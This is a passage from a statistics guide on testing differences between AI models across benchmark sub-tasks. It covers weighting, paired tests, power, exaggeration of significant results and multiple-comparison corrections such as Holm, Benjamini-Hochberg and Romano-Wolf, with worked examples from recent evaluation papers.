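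The equal-weight average of K sub-tasks has the standard error

SE(average) = (1/K) × √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²),

where each term on the right is the standard error of one sub-task's delta. The formula assumes that the sub-tasks contain different items. If they are properties scored on the same records, the analyst should average each record's deltas and then redraw records, as with the invoices.

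### A large sub-task and a small one

Suppose a benchmark has one sub-task of 450 items and another of 50, with these results:

| | Wins | Losses | Delta | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large sub-task (450 items) | 54 | 45 | +2.0 | 2.2 | −2.3 to +6.3 |
| Small sub-task (50 items) | 13 | 3 | +20.0 | 7.5 | +5.3 to +34.7 |
| All items pooled | 67 | 48 | +3.8 | 2.1 | −0.4 to +8.0 |
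| Equal-weight average | | | +11.0 | 3.9 | +3.4 to +18.6 |

The pooled lead is not significant (p = 0.08), but the equal-weight lead clearly is (p = 0.005). Equal weighting makes each item in the small sub-task count nine times as much as an item in the large one. The small sub-task therefore accounts for most of the lead and 92% of the variance.

Both calculations are correct. Pooling suits a buyer whose own requests come in the same nine-to-one mix, and equal weighting suits a developer who cares equally about the two skills. The analyst should choose the weights before seeing the results. With these sub-tasks, computing both and reporting the more flattering one would raise the false positive rate for two equally good systems from 5% to about 9%.

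The scoring scale also affects how much each task counts. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) warns that some tasks may dominate a raw average, because tasks differ in their chance level and in the range of scores that models reach. It compares four ways of rescaling scores, and also compares the plain task average with a category mean, which averages the tasks within each category first. These choices also affect deltas. For example, rescaling scores so that chance performance is 0 and perfect performance is 1 doubles every gain on a true-or-false task, but doesn't change gains on a task where guessing has no chance of success.

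*skLEP* (2025), a Slovak language benchmark, gives a similar reason for distrusting plain averages. A one-point gain removes 20% of the errors on one task but only about 3% on question answering. The benchmark therefore reports the average reduction in errors alongside the average score.

### Has a cheaper model lost accuracy?

Pooling and equal weighting can give opposite results on real benchmarks. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested a pruned version of Llama-3.1 8B, with many of its weights removed, on six benchmarks with 25,282 items in total. Its pooled accuracy was 2.6 points below the original's, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹. The losses were concentrated in two large benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro. The pruned model gained five and eight points on two small ones, so its equal-weight average rose by 0.4 points. The formula above gives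 that rise a standard error of about 0.5, so an analyst who used equal weights would have found no evidence of a loss.

Kübler and colleagues wanted a single decision on whether a cheaper version of a model had become less accurate. On each benchmark they use an exact McNemar test, one-sided because only a loss matters. They then combine the benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the discordant items from all benchmarks and runs one McNemar test.
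- The max-drop test finds the benchmark with the largest loss relative to its standard error, then simulates coin tosses on all the benchmarks to see how often chance alone produces a largest loss of that size.
- Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the separate p-values. Six independent benchmarks with p = 0.15 each, none of them convincing alone, combine to p = 0.03.

In their simulations, the pooled test was the most sensitive when every benchmark had deteriorated equally, and the max-drop test was the most sensitive when only one had. Fisher's method fell in between. Splitting or merging benchmarks changes the results of Fisher's method and the max-drop test, but not those of the pooled test, so anyone using either of the first two should fix the grouping in advance.

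Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This rule could produce a false alarm in up to 15% of comparisons, although the rate in simulations was usually lower. As a check, they reran the unmodified 8B model in four ways that should not affect its accuracy, such as on different hardware. Rounding errors still changed the scores of 1.3% to 2.8% of items, but the tests flagged none of these runs.

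The paper's abstract says that the tests can confidently detect losses of 0.3 points. The evidence comes from a 70-billion-parameter model that stored its intermediate results less precisely. It lost 453 items and gained 395 out of 20,282, a drop of 0.29 points. The pooled p-value was 0.025, and tripling it to allow for three tests gives 0.075, so "confidently" is too strong. The evidence is convincing for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose score fell by 0.79 points after the same change, with a pooled p-value of 0.00002.

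Their power formula is a better guide to the method's sensitivity. On the 70B model's benchmarks, where 4.2% of items were discordant, the pooled test would detect a true loss of 0.36 points 80% of the time. With the running example's 500 items and 23% discordance, the loss would have to be about 5.3 points to be detected as often.

An overall verdict needs a precise question, as one result shows. The 8B model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. The other two tests both gave p-values of about 0.013, mainly because the model lost 17 items and gained 4 on the science benchmark GPQA. The model may well have become worse on one benchmark without a detectable loss on the average item.

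### From these sub-tasks to others like them

Redrawing items leaves out the luck of which sub-tasks the benchmark's designers included. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, separate the variation between tasks from the variation within them. Applied to deltas from K sub-tasks of equal size, the decomposition gives

SE(average) = √[(between-sub-task variance + within-sub-task variance)/K].

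The between-sub-task variance describes how much the system's true advantage differs from one sub-task to another. The within-sub-task variance is the squared standard error of one sub-task's delta. Adding items shrinks only the within-sub-task variance.

The gap between two models can vary widely from task to task. Sälevä and colleagues compared Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B on a question-answering test in several languages. One model led by 20 points in Hindi and the other by 6 points in German, with standard errors of only 0.9 and 1.4 points. Adding more Hindi questions, however many, would not show which model is better in an untested language.

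Suppose the true advantage in the running example varied between sub-tasks with a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error for a claim about sub-tasks in general would be 2.8 points instead of 2.1. With only ten sub-tasks, we would also use the t distribution's multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval would run from −1.4 to +11.4, so the lead would no longer be significant. Even with unlimited items in every sub-task, the margin of error would still be 4.3 points.

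Ten sub-tasks also give a poor estimate of how much the deltas vary between sub-tasks. The observed deltas here would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 16. A percentile interval from resampling ten sub-tasks is typically about 18% too narrow, for the same reasons as an interval from resampling ten items. Designers also choose sub-tasks deliberately, often because data already exist, so treating them as a random sample of "sub-tasks of this kind" is even less realistic than treating items as a random sample of "questions like these".

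For this calculation, the analyst should resample whole sub-tasks but not the items within them. Each sub-task's observed delta already includes the noise from its items, so resampling the items too would count that noise twice and raise the standard error here from 2.8 to 3.5 points.

### First place in 52% of resamples, or in 27%

In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) resampled tasks to see how much the models' ranking depended on the choice of tasks. They trained five models with about a billion parameters each and tested them on 11 tasks. One model, TGTree, was trained on text with added markers for grammatical phrases. Another, Pause-2, was trained on text with two meaningless pause tokens after each ordinary token, which gave it a similar amount of extra computation without the grammar.

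TGTree had the highest average accuracy, 55.88% against 55.80% for Pause-2. When the researchers redrew the 11 tasks 10,000 times, using the same draw for every model, the shares of first places were:

| | TGTree | Pause-2 | Pause-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 tasks | 52.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| Without BoolQ | 27.0% | 67.3% | 5.7% |

TGTree leads Pause-2 by an average of 0.08 points across 11 tasks, but trails by 0.33 without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ is the only task on which TGTree was significantly ahead, by 4.2 points. The suite also contains two versions of MMLU and two of ARC, a science test. Averaging each pair into one score first, as a category mean would, raises the lead to 0.54 points. Based on the published per-task differences, the standard error of the 0.08-point lead is about 0.4 points if only these 11 tasks matter and 0.7 if they represent a wider set, so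 neither model is detectably better in either case.

The bootstrap treats the observed gap between models as the true one, even when chance alone could have produced it, so a model that comes first in 52% of resamples does not necessarily have a 52% chance of being the best. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that the usual justification for the bootstrap also fails for rankings with ties. They correct for this by drawing fewer items in each resample, such as 268 of the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On that benchmark, the two models tied at the top each came first in about 30% of resamples, and the next model in 26%.

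### Each sub-task as one observation

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treats the data sets as the sample. Each data set contributes one number, the difference between the two systems' scores, so the sample size is the number of data sets, however many items they contain. Demšar objects to averaging these differences because a point on one data set may not be comparable to a point on another, and because one exceptional result can outweigh many ordinary ones.

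The sign test avoids both problems by counting only wins and losses, as the exact McNemar test does for items, except that a tie counts as half a win for each system. With ten data sets, one system must win nine for significance at the 5% level, so the test is weak. If the new system truly led by five points on every sub-task in the running example, the 50-item deltas would still vary randomly, and the sign test would detect the lead only about 30% of the time, compared with about 65% for the pooled test.

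The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences. The analyst ranks the deltas from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses. For TGTree against Pause-2, one task is an exact tie, and Demšar's rule is to drop a single tie. The other ten give:

| | Ranks | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks TGTree won | 2, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 30 |
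| Tasks Pause-2 won | 1, 3, 4, 8, 9 | 25 |

With ten deltas, the smaller rank sum must be 8 or less for significance, so 25 is far from significant. Because BoolQ already has the highest rank, the rank sums would be the same if TGTree's lead there had been 40 points instead of 4, even though its average lead would have risen to 3.3 points.

TGTree won all 11 tasks against Terminal, the model trained on plain text. Both tests give p = 0.001, even though only five of the wins were individually significant. The two versions of MMLU overlap, but counting them as one task still leaves ten wins out of ten and p = 0.002. Demšar advises against counting only significant wins, because nobody would attribute 1,000 wins on 1,000 data sets to luck, even if none of them were individually significant.

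Demšar compared the tests on 1,000 random selections of ten data sets from a collection of 40. The Wilcoxon test found a difference more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test was by far the weakest. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test unless there are many data sets or good reason to think the differences are normally distributed. But the right answers in these experiments were unknown, so a test that found differences more often was not necessarily correct more often.

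### On how many sub-tasks is the system better?

A system can be better on average while improving only a few sub-tasks. Instead of averaging, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, estimate a minimum number of data sets on which one system truly beats another. Counting the significant results is unreliable. In their simulation of two equally good systems on 100 independent data sets, the count included at least one false win 96% of the time.

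To show that a system is better on at least u data sets, the analyst sets aside the u − 1 smallest p-values and tests whether the remaining data sets still contain evidence of a win. If they do, the analyst concludes that the system is better on at least u data sets. The analyst starts at u = 1 and raises u until the result is no longer significant. The test on the remaining p-values can be Fisher's method or a Bonferroni version, which multiplies the smallest remaining p-value by the number that remain.

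Dror and colleagues applied this method to two grammatical parsers, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English. Mate scored higher on all seven, but only two p-values were below 0.05. Setting aside the four smallest p-values leaves 0.097, 0.098 and 0.166, which Fisher's method combines to 0.045. Setting aside the fifth smallest as well gives 0.083, which is above 0.05. The conclusion is that Mate is better on at least five of the seven genres, although the method does not identify which five. Identifying particular data sets requires a correction for multiple tests, such as Holm's.

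Fisher's method assumes that the data sets are independent. When the researchers simulated equally good systems on data sets with partly correlated results, the method wrongly detected at least one win 23% of the time, compared with 5% for the Bonferroni version. Bonferroni is therefore the better choice for properties scored on the same records, though it is much stricter. It would support claiming a win for Mate in only one genre.

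The p-values must also be one-sided, testing whether the named system wins. In another example, Dror and colleagues list six languages on which a word-tagging model called Mimick outperforms a rival, but their table shows Mimick scoring lower on three of them (Tamil, Basque and Indonesian). The p-values seem not to distinguish wins from losses, so the paper's count of 16 languages out of 23 is better read as the number on which the two models differ.

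## What goes wrong when many sub-tasks are tested?

Readers of a benchmark table usually want to know which sub-tasks improved, but running the paired test on each one is an unreliable way to find out. Chance alone often makes at least one result in ten significant, and most real improvements don't reach significance when each test has only 50 items.

### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the two systems are equally good on every sub-task. A test at level α then avoids a false positive with probability 1 − α. If the m tests are independent, all of them avoid one with probability (1 − α)^m, so

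P(at least one false positive) = 1 − (1 − α)^m.

At the usual level of 0.05, this gives:

| Independent tests | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false positive | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 95% |
| At least one false win for the new system | 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% | 78% |

The second row applies to a developer who reports only improvements. It is lower because a two-sided test divides its 5% equally between false wins and false losses. The expected number of false positives across m tests is m × α, or 0.5 for ten tests. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests, which produce about three false positives.

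These figures assume that each test gives a false positive exactly 5% of the time. The exact McNemar test has a lower rate on small sub-tasks. With 50 items and the running example's 23% discordance, the rate is about 2.4%, so ten tests would produce at least one false positive about a fifth of the time.

### Ten sub-tasks or ten properties

Sub-tasks with different items come close to the independence that the formula assumes. Once the two models are fixed, luck in the choice of algebra questions has no bearing on luck in the choice of history questions. (A claim about training methods is different, because one lucky training run can raise the scores on every sub-task.)

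Properties scored on the same records are not independent, because their deltas tend to vary together. For ten tests whose deltas all have the same correlation with each other, and approximately normal distributions, the chances are:

| Correlation between deltas | At least one false positive | Average number when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 2.9 |
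| 1 | 5% | 10 |

The expected number of false positives is 0.5 in every row. With correlation, fewer samples produce any false positives, but those that do tend to produce several at once. Three significant properties out of ten may therefore look like three separate confirmations when they all come from the same lucky sample of invoices.

### Tests that never reach the table

The m in the formula counts every test the analyst ran, including those left out of the published table. Suppose an analyst tries two prompts and two metrics on each of ten sub-tasks and publishes the most favourable combination. If those 40 tests were independent, they would give at least one false positive 87% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is between 40% and 87%.

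Choosing a checkpoint by its test score has a similar effect. If five checkpoints are exactly as good as the baseline and their deltas have a correlation of 0.5, the best-scoring one will appear significantly better than the baseline about 9% of the time, instead of 2.5%. Regrouping the items by topic, then difficulty, then length creates a new set of tests each time.

Adding models quickly increases the number of tests. Comparing every pair of K models takes K(K − 1)/2 tests (*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, 2026), so five models would need 10 tests per sub-task, or 100 across ten sub-tasks. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons on MMLU, not just the eight between neighbouring models, because ignoring tests that were run but not reported is a common error.

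### What a 50-item sub-task can detect

In the running example, the variance of a per-item delta is 0.2275. The standard error for a 50-item sub-task is therefore √(0.2275/50), or about 6.7 points, so only deltas beyond about 13 points are significant. Each item is worth 2 points, so the smallest significant delta is 14 points.

A true difference of 13 points would still reach significance only about half the time, since the observed delta is equally likely to fall above or below the true one. To reach it 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero:

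minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE.

For a 50-item sub-task, the minimum detectable gap is about 19 points. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests raises the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and the minimum gap to about 25 points. An accuracy gap can't exceed the share of items on which the systems disagree, which is 23% overall, so a sub-task could have a true gap of 25 points only if the systems disagreed on it more often than average.

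A test can still detect differences smaller than the minimum detectable difference. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes these smaller effects as "only more often missed than found". That is correct below about 70% of the minimum, or 13 points here. Between 13 and 19 points, the test finds the difference more often than it misses it.

A non-significant result on a small test is weak evidence that nothing changed. For example, *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) measured a difference of 0.009 between two ways of storing a model's memories, but with 172 cases it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.033 or more. The paper concludes that there may be no effect, or one too small to detect.

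### How many items would be enough?

Rearranging the formula gives the number of items needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% power:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(delta)/δ².

For a five-point difference and the running example's variance, this is 7.85 × 0.2275/0.05², or about 715 items per sub-task. Ten sub-tasks would need more than 7,000 items instead of 500. With the Bonferroni correction, each sub-task would need about 1,210. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many items.

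Miller uses the same formula to recommend at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example where detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. The example assumes a variance of 1/9 and no randomness in the answers. At the running example's rate of disagreement, detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,000 questions, or fewer if the analyst averaged repeated answers.

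Even whole benchmarks can be too small for close comparisons. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons between open-weight models, 11 had too few items to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These 11 included all seven comparisons with gaps of two points or less, but none of the 23 with gaps above five points. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests multiplies the required number of items by 2.11, which left 14 comparisons with too few. Because the power calculation uses the observed gap, it adds no information to the p-value. Without the correction, it is the same as requiring z of at least 2.8 instead of 1.96.

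Some benchmark designers choose not to test their smallest groups. *PolyRoute* (2026) tests how well models assign messages in twelve languages to the right department, with about 26 items per language. Two systems that disagree on 25% of the items in one language can differ in accuracy by at most 25 points, but by the benchmark's formula they would need a gap of 34 points to be reliably separated at the 0.01 level. The benchmark therefore doesn't rank systems within a language.

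*Qistas* (2026), a fairness evaluation built from pairs of test cases, set a similar rule before collecting data. It runs tests only on whole categories of measurement and reports only intervals for subject areas with 30 to 40 pairs. The reason is low power, since the paper calculates that with nine discordant pairs, the exact McNemar test has 80% power only if 91% of such pairs truly go in one direction. In the running example, each sub-task has 11 or 12 discordant items, and the overall split is only 61% to 39%.

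### The same gain on 238 cases and on 955

Hendriks (2026), in *MetroLLM-Bench*, shows what a larger test can do with effects of one or two points. The benchmark has 955 cases in which a language model runs a ticket kiosk for a metro system, finding routes, calculating fares and responding to disruptions. Hendriks used 717 cases to generate training data for smaller models and held out the other 238. The table gives the change in score after fine-tuning, with paired-bootstrap intervals:

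| Model size | 238 held-out cases | All 955 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | +1.97 (−0.17 to +4.16) | +1.72 (+0.72 to +2.74) |
| 27 billion parameters | −0.94 (−2.26 to +0.39) | −1.09 (−1.82 to −0.38) |

The estimates barely changed, but the intervals became about half as wide, as expected with four times as many cases. The smaller model's gain and the larger model's loss were significant only on the full set. For the smaller model, the held-out interval implies a minimum detectable difference of about 3.1 points, so the test would miss a true gain of two points more often than it would detect it.

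Hendriks treats the full set as a secondary analysis because it includes the training cases. Memorising those cases could inflate the fine-tuned model's score, but the published averages imply a gain of about 1.6 points on the 717 training cases, which is no larger than the gain on the held-out cases. Memorisation is a less plausible explanation for the 27B result, because it should have helped the fine-tuned model, which still did worse than the original.

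Two kinds of selection remain. These are two of the four main comparisons Hendriks chose, and he did not correct for multiple tests. The leaderboard also ranks several other models using whichever settings scored best for each on the same 238 cases, which Hendriks acknowledges makes their scores somewhat optimistic.

### Why the significant sub-task looks too good

Suppose the new system truly leads by five points on each of the ten sub-tasks. Each test would have about an 11% chance of showing a significant win, so on average about one of the ten would be significant. The number would be zero in about 30% of studies, one in 38%, and more than one in the rest. The baseline would appear to be ahead on about two sub-tasks. A reader who saw one significant win would probably conclude that the gain was confined to that sub-task, even though the true gain was the same on all ten.

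Any significant win would also overstate the true gain of five points by a factor of at least 2.6, because a delta has to exceed 13 points to be significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. Here it is about 3.3, so a typical significant sub-task would show a lead of more than 16 points. About 3% of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

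At 80% power the exaggeration ratio is only 1.12. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power falls below 50%. A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse. To reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, a sub-task would need a delta of about 19 points, nearly four times the true value.

The ratio depends on the true difference, which the analyst has to assume. Gelman and Carlin recommend basing that assumption on outside evidence, because the study's own estimate may already be exaggerated. Another sub-task result from the same table would often have the same problem, but the overall delta is less affected because nobody selected it for being large. According to *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Gelman has since said that he would not use the calculation in practice and sees its value as rhetorical. The calculation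 is still a good warning against taking the size of a surprising result literally.

Singling out the most extreme results exaggerates differences even without a significance test. If the true lead is five points on all ten sub-tasks, the highest observed lead will average about 15 points and the lowest about −5. In MetroLLM-Bench, the original 27B model beat GPT-5.4 by 13.5 points on 20 accessibility cases and lost to it by 13.7 on 22 cases about time. These were the largest gaps in each direction among eleven categories, so the true differences are probably smaller. Hendriks did not run paired tests on the categories.

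Leaderboards have the same problem when they rank many models. Xu and colleagues estimate that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2%, was inflated by 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. To check their correction for this inflation, the researchers ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

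### "Significant here, not there"

Suppose the new system wins ten items and loses two on a reasoning sub-task, and wins six and loses five on a coding sub-task, with 50 items in each:

| | Delta | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +16 | 6.5 | 0.015 |
| Coding | +2 | 6.6 | 0.76 |
| Difference | +14 | 9.3 | 0.13 |

It is tempting to write that the new system improves reasoning but not coding. Yet the first two p-values each compare a delta with zero, and neither compares the sub-tasks with each other. The test of that claim, which statisticians call an interaction test, divides the difference between the deltas by its own standard error:

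z = (delta₁ − delta₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

Here z is 1.5, and the interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +32 points, so the data are compatible with the same improvement on both sub-tasks.

The difference is noisier than either delta because it contains the errors of both. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, shows how misleading the separate p-values can be. Results with p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 have z-scores of 1.28 and 2.81. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its standard error, even though the p-values seem far apart.

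The mistake is common in published research. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex or gender. In 111, the researchers had tested males and females separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference in effect. Only 48 articles reported an appropriate comparison that supported the title. In another 18, the researchers had made the appropriate comparison and found no significant difference, but made the claim anyway.

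The formula above assumes that the two sub-tasks have different items. If the sub-tasks are two properties of the same records, the analyst subtracts one property's delta from the other's on each record, then runs an ordinary paired bootstrap on these differences.

Comparing two sub-tasks takes even more data than testing one. With 50 items in each, two deltas must differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant, and the minimum detectable difference is about 27 points. Choosing which sub-tasks to compare after seeing the results also invalidates the test. If the new system's true lead were the same on all ten sub-tasks, the highest and lowest observed deltas would still differ significantly in 63% of studies.

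A single test of whether the lead differs between sub-tasks avoids that choice. For each sub-task, the analyst subtracts the average delta from the sub-task's delta, divides by the standard error and squares the result. If the true lead is the same everywhere, the sum over ten sub-tasks averages about 9 and exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. This test also has limited power, and would detect variation in the true lead with a standard deviation of 6 points only about 40% of the time.

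## How can the sub-task tests be corrected?

A correction lowers the p-value threshold for each sub-task, so that testing many of them produces fewer false positives. The Bonferroni and Holm methods limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the chance of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the significant results. All three need only a list of p-values, so they work with any of the paired tests.

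### Three corrections for the same ten p-values

Suppose ten sub-tasks give the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. (They are illustrative and don't come from the running example.)

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
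| 4 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |
| Significant | 6 uncorrected | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, so a p-value must be 0.005 or less to pass. Only the first does. If no sub-task had a true difference, each test would have at most a 0.5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of one or more false positives across the ten tests would be at most the sum, 5%. This holds however the tests are related. *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) shows that when some differences are real, the limit falls to 5% multiplied by the share of sub-tasks with no true difference.

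Correction makes differences much harder to detect on small sub-tasks. Those in the running example have 11 or 12 discordant items each. With 11, even a ten-to-one split gives an exact McNemar p-value of 0.012, so a result would pass the corrected threshold only if the same system were right on all 11.

Holm's method starts with the same cut-off but relaxes it after each success:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/10.
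2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on.
3. Stop at the first failure. That test and all those after it are not significant.

Here 0.0052 passes because its cut-off is 0.0056, and 0.012 fails. Holm's method also works for any relationship between the tests. To see why, suppose N of the ten sub-tasks have no true difference. By Bonferroni's argument, there is at least a 95% chance that all N p-values are above 0.05/N. If they are, then when Holm's method reaches the first of these sub-tasks, at least N tests remain, so the cut-off is 0.05/N or lower. The test fails, and the procedure stops before producing a false positive.

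Holm's method can also be derived from closed testing, which Goeman and Solari (2010) describe as rejecting a null hypothesis only after rejecting every combination of null hypotheses that implies it. With ten sub-tasks, the analyst could claim a win in algebra only after rejecting all 512 combinations that include algebra's null hypothesis. Using Bonferroni's test for each combination gives exactly the same results as Holm's method.

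Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so there is no good reason to prefer Bonferroni's for p-values. It may not find any more, though. In Hemerik's example of 279 possible influences on house prices, both methods found the same 36.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with a cut-off of 0.05 × i/10. The analyst finds the largest p-value that meets its cut-off, then declares it and every smaller p-value significant. Here that is the fourth, since 0.014 is below 0.020. A p-value can be significant even if it exceeds its own cut-off. If the third and fourth had been 0.016 and 0.018, the third would have exceeded its cut-off of 0.015, but both would have been significant because the fourth was below 0.020.

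The four significant results have a weaker guarantee than Holm's two. Averaged over many studies, at most 5% of a study's significant results would be false positives, counting a study with no significant results as zero. This limit applies to the whole list, so it isn't guaranteed for two results that an analyst picks out of the four for a headline.

The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows any dependence but divides every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.93. Only the first of the ten p-values would then pass.

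Software often reports adjusted p-values, which a reader can compare with 0.05. The p-value of 0.0052 becomes 0.052 under Bonferroni, 0.047 under Holm and 0.026 under Benjamini-Hochberg. Hemerik warns that an adjusted p-value may depend on the other tests, so it cannot be interpreted without them.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether 16 language models act on needs that users only imply. It calculated the correlation between every pair of nine scores, three of its own and six from standard benchmarks, and applied Holm's method to the 36 tests. After this correction, two of its scores were still significantly correlated with all six standard benchmarks. The third, for useful help offered after the user says the task is finished, was not significantly correlated with any of them.

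That third score's average correlation with the standard benchmarks was still 0.51. With 16 models, a single correlation of that size has an uncorrected p-value of about 0.04. Failing Holm's test is therefore weak evidence that the third score measures something separate. The direct comparison is better evidence, because the third score's average correlation was lower than the average correlation among the standard benchmarks, with an interval for the gap from 0.08 to 0.57.

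### One bootstrap for all the properties

Bonferroni and Holm allow for the worst possible relationship between the tests. For properties of the same records, the paired bootstrap can measure how strongly the deltas vary together. The max-T method uses this to set a less strict threshold:

1. For each property, divide the mean delta by its standard error and ignore the sign. Call the result t.
2. Redraw whole records with replacement, using the same records for every property.
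3. For each property, re-centre the resampled mean delta by subtracting the observed one, divide by the standard error within that resample, and ignore the sign.
4. Record only the largest of these values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values is the threshold.
6. Declare a property significant if its t is above the threshold.

The table contains a false positive only if at least one property exceeds the threshold by chance, and the largest value exceeds the threshold in 5% of resamples.

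The Romano-Wolf procedure adds steps like Holm's. The analyst sets aside the properties that passed, finds the largest value among the rest in each existing resample, and computes a new threshold. The new threshold can't be higher than the old one, so more properties may pass. The analyst repeats this until a round adds none.

Romano and Wolf (2016), in *Efficient computation of adjusted p-values for resampling-based stepdown multiple testing*, give a shortcut that avoids repeating the rounds for each significance level. The analyst sorts the properties by t, largest first. For the property at rank s,

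adjusted p = (b + 1)/(B + 1),

where b is now the number of the B resamples in which the largest value among ranks s and below exceeds that property's t. If the result is smaller than the adjusted p-value of the property above, the analyst raises it to match. Without that step, the last property would keep its uncorrected p-value.

The method gains most when the correlation is strong. For ten properties with equally correlated, roughly normal deltas, the first-round threshold corresponds to these p-values:

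| Correlation between deltas | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for each p-value | 0.0051 | 0.0065 | 0.012 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.005 in every case, so a correlation of 0.5 helps only a little. If all ten properties were perfectly correlated, there would in effect be only one test and no need for a correction. The gain can be larger with more tests. In *The Romano–Wolf multiple-hypothesis correction in Stata*, Clarke, Romano and Wolf (2020) calculate that the cut-off for 100 one-sided tests rises from 0.0005 with no correlation to 0.0012 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.0089 at 0.9.

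When the sub-tasks have different items, there is almost nothing to gain, because their deltas are close to independent and so the cut-off stays at about 0.0051. Holm's method is simpler and nearly as powerful.

Clarke and colleagues also simulated ten outcomes measured on the same 100 subjects, where five outcomes had a real effect of half a standard deviation. The table shows the share of real effects that each method found:

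| Correlation between outcomes | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 68.7% | 68.9% | 68.1% | 69.3% |
| Holm | 32.4% | 32.5% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Romano-Wolf | 37.3% | 38.2% | 40.1% | 46.9% |

The five-point advantage at zero correlation can't come from correlation, so it probably reflects another difference in how the two methods worked in the simulation. The growth from five points to 13 is the better measure of what the joint bootstrap adds. Even at a correlation of 0.75, the corrected tests missed about a third of the real effects that the uncorrected tests found. When no outcome had a real effect, the Romano-Wolf procedure gave a false positive in 4.6% to 4.9% of simulations, compared with 2.1% to 3.6% for Holm.

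An earlier resampling method (Westfall and Young, 1993) assumes that the joint distribution of any group of test statistics does not depend on whether the other null hypotheses are true. *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods For Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Romano and Wolf, 2003) sets out to remove this assumption. The assumption can fail for tests of correlations, but it holds for tests of mean differences, so it gives little reason to prefer one method over the other here.

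*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), a guide to studying one cause and many outcomes, recommends reporting Romano-Wolf results alongside Bonferroni's, which lets readers see how much the results depend on the correlation between outcomes. This advice is also sensible for properties scored on shared records. The analyst should check the number of resamples too, because Clarke and colleagues' software draws only 100 by default.

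### Many systems on the same items

The main recent evidence on corrections for AI evaluation comes from a slightly different design. Arawjo simulated 3 to 20 systems that all answer the same items, and compared every pair. Twenty systems give 190 comparisons. The simulations covered 11 strategies, including no correction. These are the results for right-or-wrong scores on synthetic data:

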